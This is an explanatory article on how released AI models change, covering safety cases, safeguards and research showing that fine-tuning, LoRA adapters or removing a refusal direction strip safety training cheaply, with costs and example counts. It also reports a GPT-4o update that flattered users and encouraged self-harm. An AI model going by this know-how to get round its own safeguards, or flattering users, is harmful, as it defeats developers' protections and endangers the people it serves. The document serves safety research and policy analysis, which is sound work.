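# How AI models change after release, and what this does to developers' safety guarantees

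## What a developer releases and what it claims

A company that builds a large AI model tests it, adds protections against misuse and releases it, usually with a published report describing the tests and how safe the company believes the model is. After release, people use the model in ways the company never tested. Customers retrain it, outsiders find ways around its protections, and researchers discover abilities or faults that the tests missed. Whether the company's safety statement still holds depends partly on what it released and how it worded the statement.

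### Weights and refusals

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a large network of simple computing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, stored as a number called a weight, and the model's billions of weights determine how it responds to a given input. An algorithm, not a programmer, sets the weights during training by repeatedly comparing the network's output with the desired output and adjusting each weight slightly to reduce the error. Anyone with the file of weights and a suitable computer has a working copy of the model.

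The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of AI risks and ways to manage them, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the developer trains the network on billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge but no reliable tendency to refuse requests. Post-training then prepares the model for use. Much of this stage is fine-tuning, which changes the weights by training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples.

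Safety training happens in the second stage. The developer pairs harmful requests with refusals and trains the model to reproduce the refusals. Human raters then score the model's answers, and further training makes the kinds of answer they scored highly more likely. Developers also attack the model with known tricks and train it to refuse those too. This training produces a tendency to refuse, stored in the same weights as everything else the model learned. The model does not check requests against a list of banned topics. It refuses when its weights make a refusal the most likely answer, and it usually still has the knowledge needed for a harmful answer.

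Refusals are uneven because models learn them through training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites findings that chatbots are more likely to behave harmfully in languages that were scarce in their training data, and notes that developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it. For the same reason, a little more training can remove the tendency to refuse, which cost under twenty cents in one early experiment.

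### What surrounds a hosted model

Most people never handle a model's weights. They use a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers and is available only through the provider's service. This means they are using a system that contains a model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system, and GPT-5 is one of the models OpenAI has run in it. A safeguard is any measure against harmful use, and it can be built into the model, as refusals are, or added around it.

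The simplest addition to the model is a set of system instructions, text that the provider places before the user's message to set the model's role and limits. These instructions are only more text in the input, and the user's message can sometimes override them.

Classifiers are separate AI systems, usually smaller than the model, that check requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two. One reads the model's answer as the model produces it, and the other reads the user's request, partly to catch attempts to trick the first. Anthropic trains both on artificial examples generated from a written description of permitted and forbidden content, so it can revise the description and retrain the classifiers without changing the model. Its later *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) adds a probe, a simple detector that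 reads the protected model's activations, the intermediate values the network computes on its way to an answer. When every detector was set to refuse 0.1 per cent of a collection of real chatbot conversations, a probe and an external classifier made more independent errors than two external classifiers did. An attack that gets past one is therefore less likely to get past the other.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuller set of safeguards that an imaginary developer could use. The developer checks the identity of account holders. Its classifiers log every incident, and a user who keeps sending suspicious requests is suspended, then warned, then banned, and in the worst cases reported to the authorities. The developer also pays for reports of jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting an unaltered model to do what its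 safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak is a single jailbreak that unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. Every 24 hours, the developer retrains the assistant and the classifiers on any jailbreaks received. The design is hypothetical, but the authors chose safeguards they expected leading companies to use.

### Three forms of access

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven levels of access to a model, from none to the release of weights, code and training data. Three forms of access matter for what happens after release.

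With hosted use, a person sends requests and gets answers. Every safeguard stays in place, and the provider can change any of them overnight.

With hosted fine-tuning, a customer can also retrain a model without seeing its weights. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes the process. The customer picks a Gemini model and uploads a file of examples (Google suggests at least 100 to 500), and Google trains a tuned version and runs it on its own servers. The customer can also choose an "adapter size". Adapters are a shortcut for retraining, and the best-known kind, LoRA, leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices whose product is added to them. If one layer's weights form a matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, W holds nearly 17 million numbers. LoRA trains two thin matrices, B with 8 columns and A with 8 rows, and the layer computes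 with W + BA. Together, B and A hold about 65,500 numbers, or 0.4 per cent as many as W. Training so few numbers can still change the model's behaviour a great deal, and a model that runs on W + BA is an altered model even though W is unchanged.

Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) concluded that fine-tuning services bring the risk of hosted models much closer to that of downloadable ones. Its experiments on GPT-3.5 support this conclusion with respect to refusals. But the provider still holds the tuned model, and can screen the training examples, run classifiers on the model's inputs and outputs, and switch it off.

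Sources disagree about which OpenAI models customers can tune this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as its example, while the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) lists only o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-4.1 for OpenAI. The Institute's list looks right, since OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its running list of model retirements, names no fine-tuned version of GPT-5. OpenAI is closing the service. New customers lost access on 7 May 2026, and active customers cannot start new training jobs from 6 January 2027, although models they have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base model.

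The third form is the open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek's R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.6 as leading models released this way. It said OpenAI, Google, xAI and Alibaba had released the weights of weaker models while keeping their best private. It found no tamper-resistant safeguards on any of these open-weight models. Tampering means altering a model's weights or internal activations, and a safeguard's tamper resistance is how much tampering it withstands before it fails on a model that is still useful. Developers also cannot enforce the safeguards they would place around a hosted model. They can publish a classifier with the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such tools trivial for the user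 to disable.

### What counts as a change

People speak of a model "changing after release" when quite different things have happened, and a small formula helps to keep them apart. Let q(x) be the share of all requests that are of type x. Let h(x) be the probability that the model, with its present weights, gives a harmful answer to such a request, and b(x) the probability that the safeguards around the model stop that answer. The rate of harmful answers per request is then

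r = Σ q(x) · h(x) · (1 − b(x)),

summed over all types of request.

Fine-tuning and direct editing change the weights, and therefore change h. A modifier is a person or company that does this to a model someone else developed. The modifier's aim may be harmless, such as building a better customer-service bot.

A jailbreak changes q but not the weights. People start sending requests of a type for which h was already high and b already low. The same is true of a loophole, a gap between what a safeguard or rule blocks and what its makers meant it to block. Software that lets an unaltered model use tools or work through a task in many steps also changes q, because it gives the model inputs that the tests did not contain.

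Sometimes nothing on the right-hand side changes, but a researcher shows that a model could already do something at release that its tests had missed. The rate r stays the same and only the estimate of it changes, so a claim based on the old estimate may have been false from the first day. Such a discovery often comes with a jailbreak, because whoever publishes a jailbreak informs the developer and misusers at the same time. The discovery and the jailbreak are still worth separating, because a developer can be wrong about a model that nobody has yet misused.

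The developer's own updates also alter h or b, but the developer decides on them and can test the new version before anyone uses it. Testing does not always catch problems. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, which OpenAI reversed after outside evaluation found excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm. A provider can also withdraw a hosted model, as happened with Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2026. More often, it replaces a model on schedule. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, except in safety emergencies. It will shut off the original GPT-5 on 11 December 2026 and suggests GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement. A safety claim about "ChatGPT" that names no version therefore refers to a product whose underlying model OpenAI keeps replacing.

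### The form of a safety claim

Engineers in older industries have long had to make a safety case, an argument that a machine is safe, before they may run it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses a British defence standard's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also ties the argument to a given context. A safety case therefore cannot establish that a system is safe in general.

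*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) specifies what the setting must include. Its definitions give safety claims a general form: system S, under access A, over period T, causes harm H at a rate below p.

S includes the model, the software around it and the staff who review flagged answers, so a company that dismisses those reviewers has changed S. A is the set of assumptions about who can do what. Two examples in *Safety Cases* are that the weights are secure from human actors and that companies with fine-tuning access will follow the terms of service. T is the period the argument covers, after which someone has to make it again. H must be a definite outcome. For p, Clymer and colleagues suggest a probability, such as 0.1 per cent, that a catastrophe happens within the period, with lower values for worse catastrophes. The 2025 example instead sets an upper limit on the expected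 amount of harm.

The unit of p matters a good deal. If one answer in a million is harmful and users send ten million requests a day, the model gives ten harmful answers a day. A harmful answer causes harm only if somebody acts on it. Clymer and colleagues model that step in terms of time, using the number of hours a novice would be willing to spend and how many of those hours the safeguards use up.

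### Four claims about one model

Tern is a hypothetical hosted assistant. The harm in question is that it enables someone without training to produce working ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Tern's developer could try to reassure the public in four ways.

"It cannot" is a claim about ability. To support it, the developer gives Tern tasks that anyone making ransomware would have to master and shows that Tern fails them. Clymer and colleagues call this an inability argument. They say the model should still fail after testers have fine-tuned it to succeed, and in any realistic setting, including on unmonitored computers. A jailbreak that only removes refusals does not weaken a claim tested this way, because the claim does not depend on refusals.

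A developer who says "it will not" accepts that the model has the ability and relies on its behaviour. For Tern, the claim is that it could write the ransomware but reliably declines. Such a claim holds only "under the deployment conditions specified in the safety case", as *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) puts it in the parallel case of a model that could manipulate people. *Safety Cases* describes two ways the claim can fail even when the model is unaltered. Users may collectively search for jailbreaks much harder than the testers did, or some inputs may be so rare that no test sampled them but common enough to turn up among millions of users.

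The claim "It would be blocked" depends on safeguards outside the model. Even if Tern produced the code, a classifier would stop it. Retraining Tern through the provider's service doesn't necessarily invalidate this claim, since the classifiers still check the tuned model's answers. A probe that reads internal activations might need retraining, because fine-tuning can shift the values it reads. The claim would fail as soon as someone downloaded Tern, because they could run it without the classifiers.

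A developer that claims "We would notice and repair it" accepts that its safeguards may fail but promises to limit how long the failure lasts. In the 2025 example, the developer commits to correcting the deployment within one month of seeing risk rise towards the threshold, a period that Clymer and colleagues describe as an arbitrary stand-in. The developer must also estimate how much harm could occur during that month if the safeguards suddenly stopped working. If a broken classifier would let through three cases of harm a year, a month's delay would let through a quarter of a case on average, and the claim holds only if p is large enough to allow for that.

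The table shows which kinds of change can make each claim false. A change makes a claim false only if it pushes the rate of harmful answers above p, so a single harmful answer refutes a claim only if p is zero.

| Claim about Tern | Someone alters the weights | Users find new inputs or add tools | People learn more about the unchanged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It cannot" | Yes, if the training adds the missing ability | Only if they draw out an ability that the tests missed | Yes, if the tests understated its ability |
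| "It will not" | Yes, if the training weakens its refusals | Yes, if a jailbreak spreads | Yes, if its refusals were always less reliable than the tests showed |
| "It would be blocked" | Hosted: only if the altered answers get past the classifiers. Downloaded: yes | Yes, if the inputs get past the classifiers as well | Yes, if the classifiers always had gaps |
| "We would notice and repair it" | Hosted: only if monitoring misses the tuned model. Downloaded: yes | Only if the misuse outlasts the promised repair time | Only if the weakness had done harm unnoticed for longer than promised |

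An update by the developer puts every row back in question until someone has tested the new version.

"It cannot" is the most robust of the four claims and the only one that can still hold after the weights are published, provided the testers tried fine-tuning first. But developers are becoming less able to make it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expected early safety cases to rest on inability and this argument to stop working as models improved. It also judged that nobody yet had well-established methods for supporting the alternatives. In 2025 three leading developers strengthened the safeguards on new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons. A developer in that position has to base its safety argument on refusals, classifiers and rapid repair. It controls all of these while it hosts the model. If it publishes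 the weights, only the refusals remain part of the model, and anyone who downloads it can train them away.

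## Deliberate removal of refusals

Anyone who can fine-tune a model can usually remove its refusals, because the same procedure that trained the model to refuse can train it to comply. Fine-tuning makes the answers in the training examples more likely, whether those answers are refusals or instructions for a crime.

### One step of fine-tuning

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each point it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. A training example for a chat model consists of a request and the answer the trainer wants. The training program runs the model over the example, notes the probability the model gave to each token of the wanted answer, and computes the loss, a number that is large when those probabilities are small. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises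 Safety*, write the aim of fine-tuning as finding the change Δθ that minimises

Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ).

Here θ is the released model's weights and Δθ is the change training makes to them. In example i, sᵢ is the system instructions, uᵢ is the user's request and aᵢ is the desired answer.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its negative logarithm is a sum with one term per token. With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token to which it gave 0.001 adds 6.9. The program calculates the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The program then moves each weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. This is one gradient step, which the program repeats with the next batch of examples.

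LoRA follows the same steps but trains only its two small matrices, B and A, which in the earlier example held 0.4 per cent as many numbers as the layer they altered. B starts at zero, so BA adds nothing and the model behaves exactly as released until the first training step. LoRA mainly saves memory, because the program keeps gradients only for the numbers it trains. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at reduced precision, then fits on a single data-centre graphics processor (GPU).

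### What removal has cost

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2-Chat from its public weights. They collected 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the two companies' policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade the harmfulness of every answer from 1 to 5. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, raised the share of its answers that received the most harmful grade from 1.8 to 88.8 per cent. For Llama 2-Chat, ten examples raised the share from 0.3 to 50 per cent, and fifty raised it to about 80 per cent.

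The models largely stopped refusing, even on test instructions that did not overlap with the training examples, so they had done more than memorise ten bad answers. GPT-4 graded only whether an answer broke the policy and carried out the request, so the grades do not show that the answers would have worked.

*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) reports a similar result on a model ten times as large. The fine-tuning used one GPU and cost under $200, including the cost of generating the training examples. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95 per cent), and the altered model refused 5 (0.6 per cent). Adding 103 requests about copyright, a subject absent from the training examples, raised the altered model's refusal rate only to 1.9 per cent.

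The model's general abilities hardly changed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, its score went from 0.62 to 0.63. This matters because a model that stopped refusing but also lost much of its competence would be of little use to a criminal. Meta invested heavily in Llama 2-Chat's safety training and described it in detail, but Lermen and colleagues point out that Meta's report did not discuss what would happen if someone trained the model to stop refusing.

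The cost kept falling. *Badllama 3* (2024) puts the computing time needed to remove safety training at hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. It reports removing the refusals from Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes for under $2.50. The earlier $200 also paid for data, so the two figures are only loosely comparable. The training produces an adapter file of less than 100 megabytes that anyone with a copy of Llama 3 can attach to it. One person can therefore train the adapter once and share it with people who have never trained a model.

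Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, compared six methods of removing refusals on four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion weights each. They tested the modified models on 1,900 unsafe questions. Three AI classifiers voted on whether each answer was unsafe, and on a sample their agreement with human annotators was 0.84. LoRA needed the fewest training examples, and 13 (one for each category of harm) were enough for Llama 3.1, GLM-4 and Mistral.

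Google's Gemma 2 kept its refusals after fine-tuning with LoRA and the three other methods that train on a single wanted answer, but lost them after ORPO, which trains on pairs of answers, one to prefer and one to avoid. A developer who had tested Gemma 2 only against LoRA would have wrongly concluded that its refusals would survive fine-tuning. ORPO also damaged the models' usefulness less than LoRA did. Their average score on four tests of general ability was 74.7 before the attacks, 68.5 after LoRA and 73.6 after ORPO.

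Zhang and colleagues then tried to restore the refusals, as a company might do before building a product on a model from an unknown source. DPO, another method that uses pairs of answers, generally restored the most safety but reduced the models' abilities somewhat. On the copies of Gemma 2 altered with ORPO, the repair was only partly effective. Some of the repair methods made Gemma 2 less safe when the earlier attack on it had failed. A company that doesn't know where a model came from therefore can't rely on further safety training to make it safe.

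Microsoft (2026) found that a training technique developers normally use to improve a model's safety can also remove it, even when the training uses only one prompt. The technique worked on 15 language models, according to SC Media's *Single prompt can undermine AI safety, Microsoft researchers find*. *Fool's Gold* (2026), a review of this research, reports that the models remained useful afterward.

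### Refusals in the first few words

In their 2023 paper Qi and colleagues set the thousands or millions of examples used in safety training against the hundred or fewer that undid it. A later paper from an overlapping group offers an explanation. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. If x is a harmful request and h a harmful answer whose first token is h₁, then

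p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) · p(rest of h | x, h₁).

Training can bring the probability of a harmful answer close to zero by making its first token very unlikely, without changing the probability of the rest given that token. The model then refuses reliably in tests, but it would still complete the harmful answer if anything got it past the first token.

Several measurements fit this account. When the researchers gave the 330 harmful instructions to the 7-billion-weight Llama 2-Chat, 96.1 per cent of its answers opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of the model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6 per cent of the time. When the researchers started its answers with the five words "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1 per cent. Conversely, when they started the safety-trained model's answers with the first five tokens of a harmful one, it produced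 harmful content in 42.1 per cent of cases.

The same account explains why fine-tuning removes refusals so quickly. A safety-trained model gives the opening tokens of a harmful answer a very low probability, so their loss is large, while the later tokens are already fairly likely. The gradient is therefore largest on the opening tokens, where safety training made its main change. In one run on 100 harmful examples, the rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 per cent to 22.4 per cent after two gradient steps, 76.4 per cent after four and 87.9 per cent after six.

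To test whether the opening tokens cause the collapse, Qi and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty that held the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values and left the later ones much freer to move. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the rate of harmful responses was 4.6 per cent with the penalty, compared with 88.9 per cent without it. This is the strongest evidence that the opening tokens cause the collapse. As a defence, the penalty works only if whoever runs the training chooses to apply it.

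*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains why safety training is concentrated at the start of an answer. Once an answer has begun "I cannot", even a base model predicts the rest of the refusal with some confidence, so training has little to correct in the later tokens. Lyu and colleagues prove that if the base model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predicted probabilities at that position is smaller than C√(2ε), where C is a constant that depends on the network. A probability above 0.98 therefore keeps the gradient below 0.2C. In their measurements on two Llama models, however, the probability levelled off at around 0.5, where the limit is C and rules out nothing. They acknowledge that the data support only a softer version of their assumption, but argue that 0.5 is high for one exact token because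 ordinary prose usually allows many wordings. The mechanism is plausible, but the proof doesn't show how strong it is in real models.

Developers can train a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues' 2024 paper did so with artificial examples that begin as harmful answers and then turn into refusals. After this training, attacks that started the answer with five harmful tokens succeeded 2.8 per cent of the time, down from 42.1 per cent. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged form of safety training with standard DPO on three models. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe answer, the paper's measure of how strongly training suppressed the answer rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on average.

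Greater depth mostly helps against people who can only prompt a model. The deepened Llama 2-Chat lost less of its safety in ordinary fine-tuning than the original did. It remained vulnerable to training on harmful examples, though in several tests it then gave harmful answers less often than the original.

### A direction inside the network

A separate line of research looks for refusal in the model's activations. At each layer, the network represents text as a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand long, which can be pictured as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. In each they found one direction in this space that largely controls whether the model refuses. When they removed the part of the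 activations along this direction, the models stopped refusing most of a set of 100 harmful instructions. When they increased the activations along it, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga and said the information could be dangerous.

An equivalent change to the weights makes the effect permanent, with little loss of other abilities. How well it works depends on the model and its system instructions. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, the altered Qwen 72B complied with 78 per cent. The altered Llama 2-Chat 70B complied with 4.4 per cent with Meta's default system instructions and 62.9 per cent without them. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave those instructions out, so they offer no lasting protection.

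Later studies found that describing refusal as a single direction was too simple. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identified cone-shaped regions of activation space, with up to five dimensions, in which every direction affects refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 sets of requests that a model might decline, from hate speech to questions with missing information. In Gemma 2, the directions for different sets typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

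The correction changes little for safety claims. When Joad and colleagues removed the direction associated with safety, refusals of harmful requests still collapsed. The models still declined roughly 30 to 50 per cent of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities, and these made up most of the remaining refusals. Refusal has more parts than Arditi and colleagues described, but removing just one of them disables most of the refusals that matter for misuse.

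*Fool's Gold* also cites evidence that models encode a request's harmfulness separately from refusal. A model that no longer refuses harmful requests may therefore still represent internally that they are harmful.

The account based on opening words is compatible with the one based on directions. In part of their study, Joad and colleagues read the activations immediately before the first token of the answer, when the network's state determines whether the answer will open with a refusal. On both accounts, safety training slightly adjusts a model that keeps its earlier abilities, so a few examples can reverse the change.

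### How providers screen fine-tuning

Someone who has downloaded a model can do all this unobserved. A customer who fine-tunes a hosted model has to go through the provider, which can intervene. Before training, the provider can run a classifier over the uploaded examples and reject the job. During training, it can mix in its own safety examples or apply a penalty like the one that protected the first five tokens. After training, it can test the model with harmful requests and decline to run it if it answers too many.

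In 2023, Qi and colleagues tested several of these measures. They passed 100 openly harmful examples through OpenAI's general moderation tool, which flagged 17 of the requests and 21 of the answers. The screening built into the fine-tuning service flagged none. When GPT-4 graded the same examples, it gave all 100 the worst score. The service thus missed openly harmful data largely because its filter was weak or cautious, and a better one was already available.

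Better filters still missed some attacks. The researchers also wrote ten examples with no explicitly harmful content, which passed every filter they tried, including GPT-4. Training on them raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 0 to 87.3 per cent. Tests of the finished model could also miss harmful behaviour. One tuned model gave harmful answers to 4.2 per cent of the standard test questions but to 63.3 per cent of the same questions in a form known only to the attackers. Screening misses some attacks because it checks training examples one by one and tests finished models on a limited set of questions. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes how examples that each look harmless can still weaken a model's safety.

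Intervening during training prevented only some of the damage. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 safety examples with the 100 harmful ones, the rate of harmful answers fell from 91.8 to 23 per cent, still far above the 1.8 per cent measured before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals, so providers have to consider customers with no harmful intent as well.

These results describe one service in 2023 and do not measure how well providers screen today. The researchers reported them to OpenAI before publication so that it could improve its checks. The results show that providers cannot rely on a clean training file or one good set of test results to establish that a tuned model still refuses harmful requests, so they also need the classifiers around the model.

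### Who still offers hosted fine-tuning

OpenAI launched self-serve fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023. In a later announcement of new features, OpenAI said thousands of organisations had already used the service to train hundreds of thousands of models. On 2 July 2026, as an intermediate stage of the closure described earlier, OpenAI stopped accepting new training jobs from organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days.

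In its notice of 7 May 2026, OpenAI gave no reason for ending self-serve fine-tuning. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026), an article on a software company's website, reports that OpenAI cited more advanced models, which reduce the need for fine-tuning. Customers will lose this way of altering the weights of OpenAI's hosted models. Some models they have already tuned will disappear sooner, because OpenAI is due to shut down tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on 23 October 2026.

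Other large providers still offer fine-tuning. Google's documentation still describes the supervised tuning of Gemini models set out earlier. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Foundry platform, unlike OpenAI extended support for fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in February 2026. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, davevoutila (2026) said that current customers could continue to train new versions of both models on Foundry.

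## Unintended changes from ordinary fine-tuning

Most customers who fine-tune a model want it to do their own work better, such as answering questions about their products or turning plain English into database queries. Their training files contain nothing harmful, yet the training can change behaviour unrelated to the task. The model may start answering harmful requests that it used to refuse. In other cases, its general conduct changes, and it gives malicious or dangerous answers to ordinary questions. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment when it follows training on a narrow task. A test that detects one of these effects can miss the other.

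### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Qi and colleagues (2023) are known mainly for undoing safety training with ten harmful examples, but they also tested harmless ones. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 7-billion-weight Llama 2-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday requests with ordinary answers. Both models gave more harmful answers on average after this training, according to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025). Another group later found that Llama 2-Chat became less safe after training only on school mathematics problems.

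Newer models have the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) on samples from Alpaca. They then gave the tuned models Qi and colleagues' harmful instructions and had GPT-4o mini judge the answers. The table shows the percentage of instructions that drew a harmful answer, averaged over two training runs.

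| Model | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 71.2 | 44.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.3 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 57.9 | 9.1 |

Fine-tuning on 100 examples from Dolly damaged safety about as much as fine-tuning on 100 from Alpaca. Extra safety training beforehand gave little protection. Guo and colleagues trained Llama on 256 additional refusals, which reduced its rate of harmful answers to zero. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised the rate to 85.7 per cent. After safety training on about 10,000 examples, the rate again started at zero and rose to 59.6 per cent. A rate of zero before fine-tuning is therefore a poor predictor of whether a model will still refuse harmful requests afterwards.

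The highest rates come from training that visibly damaged the model. Training all of Llama's weights on 100 examples lowered its score on the academic test MMLU from 68.6 to 55.0 per cent, and a customer who checked general ability would probably have rejected that version. LoRA left the score almost unchanged, at 68.2 per cent. The last column is more worrying for a real customer, because after 5,000 examples with LoRA, Llama still scored 65.3 per cent on MMLU but answered nearly half of the harmful instructions. Qwen answered fewer than one in ten after the same training.

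The effect of fine-tuning on safety also depends on the task. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that training Llama 3.1 8B to write database queries raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 28.5 per cent after five passes through the training data, and to 45 per cent after twenty. When the model was trained on mathematics problems, the rate was 7.6 per cent after five passes and 14.5 per cent after twenty. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from an overlapping team, gives 18.5 instead of 28.5 per cent for what appears to be the same database experiment, with the same task score. Both figures show a clear increase, but its exact size is uncertain.

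Models that people publish may fare differently from models that researchers train for an experiment. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested models from Hugging Face, a website where people share weights. Seven models related to Llama 3.2 1B scored an average of 3.1 points lower on safety than Meta's own chat version, with individual results ranging from a loss of 14.2 to a gain of 6.2. The group also included Meta's base model, which never had the chat version's training, and with it the average loss was 4.9 points. A smaller group of Qwen models showed no average loss.

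These figures suggest that much public fine-tuning does less harm than the fine-tuning in the experiments, but the score may not be sensitive enough to confirm this. One of the Llama copies lost only 1.9 points even though it is labeled "abliterated", the usual term for a model whose refusals someone has deliberately removed.

### Why refusals weaken

One explanation is that training for the new task pushes on the same weights that produce refusals. The argument needs only the gradient introduced earlier. Let Lₛ be the loss on a harmful request for which the wanted answer is a refusal, and let gₛ be its gradient. Let gᵤ be the gradient of the loss on the customer's own examples. A training step of size η changes the weights by −ηgᵤ, and for a small step the refusal loss changes by approximately

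ΔLₛ ≈ −η⟨gₛ, gᵤ⟩.

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds up the results. When the gradients point in broadly opposite directions, the inner product is negative, so Lₛ rises and the refusal becomes less likely, even though no training example mentions anything harmful.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues measured the refusal gradient and the task gradient while they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. For mathematics and code, the similarity between the two fluctuated around zero and was often negative. The ten strongest directions in the refusal gradient accounted for 85 per cent of its squared size, compared with 45 per cent for mathematics and 35 per cent for code. Refusals thus depend on a small set of directions, while fine-tuning on an ordinary task moves the weights in many, probably including some of those.

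Some harmless examples weaken a model's safety more than others. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) sorted the 15,000 examples in the Dolly dataset by the size of the gradient each produced, then trained Qwen 2.5 7B on different selections of 3,000. Attacks on the model succeeded 2.1 per cent of the time before training, 18.4 per cent after training on the examples with the largest gradients, 12.7 per cent after a random selection and 5.8 per cent after a selection from the middle of the range. The examples with large gradients were mostly tasks with very short answers, such as sorting a text into a category, where the chat model would have written a longer answer. They did harm because their form was unfamiliar to the model, so a person checking the file for dangerous content would find nothing wrong with them.

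An experiment by Fraser and colleagues supports this reading. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on the questions in Alpaca and Dolly, but replaced the original answers with the model's own. The resulting model was far less harmful than the one trained on the original answers. The fine-tuning method was the same in both cases, so most of the damage must come from training the model to give answers it would not otherwise have given.

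Guo and colleagues think instead that the model still detects harmful requests, but fine-tuning breaks the routing, the last stage of computation that turns detection into refusal. They compared a safety-trained Llama with the same model after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples. At each layer, they estimated from the activations how strongly the model favoured words that begin a refusal and words that begin a compliant answer. In the tuned model, the signal for refusal still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for compliance grew earlier and ended higher.

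They then copied activations from the safe model into the tuned one, one layer at a time. Copying the final layer's activations restored 96.9 per cent of the original preference for refusing. A high figure is to be expected here, because the network computes its first word directly from these activations, so copying them should almost guarantee the safe model's choice of word.

The repair experiments are better evidence. After training on 100 harmless examples, ten examples of refusals brought the rate of harmful answers back to zero. After training on 5,000, 50 were enough. Guo and colleagues also tried starting each answer with an apology, without changing any weights. This cut harmful answers from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent in the model with more safety training, and from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent in the one with less. An apology contains no information about which requests are dangerous, so the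 model must have kept much of what it needed to refuse. The result also fits the earlier finding that safety training works mainly on the opening words of an answer.

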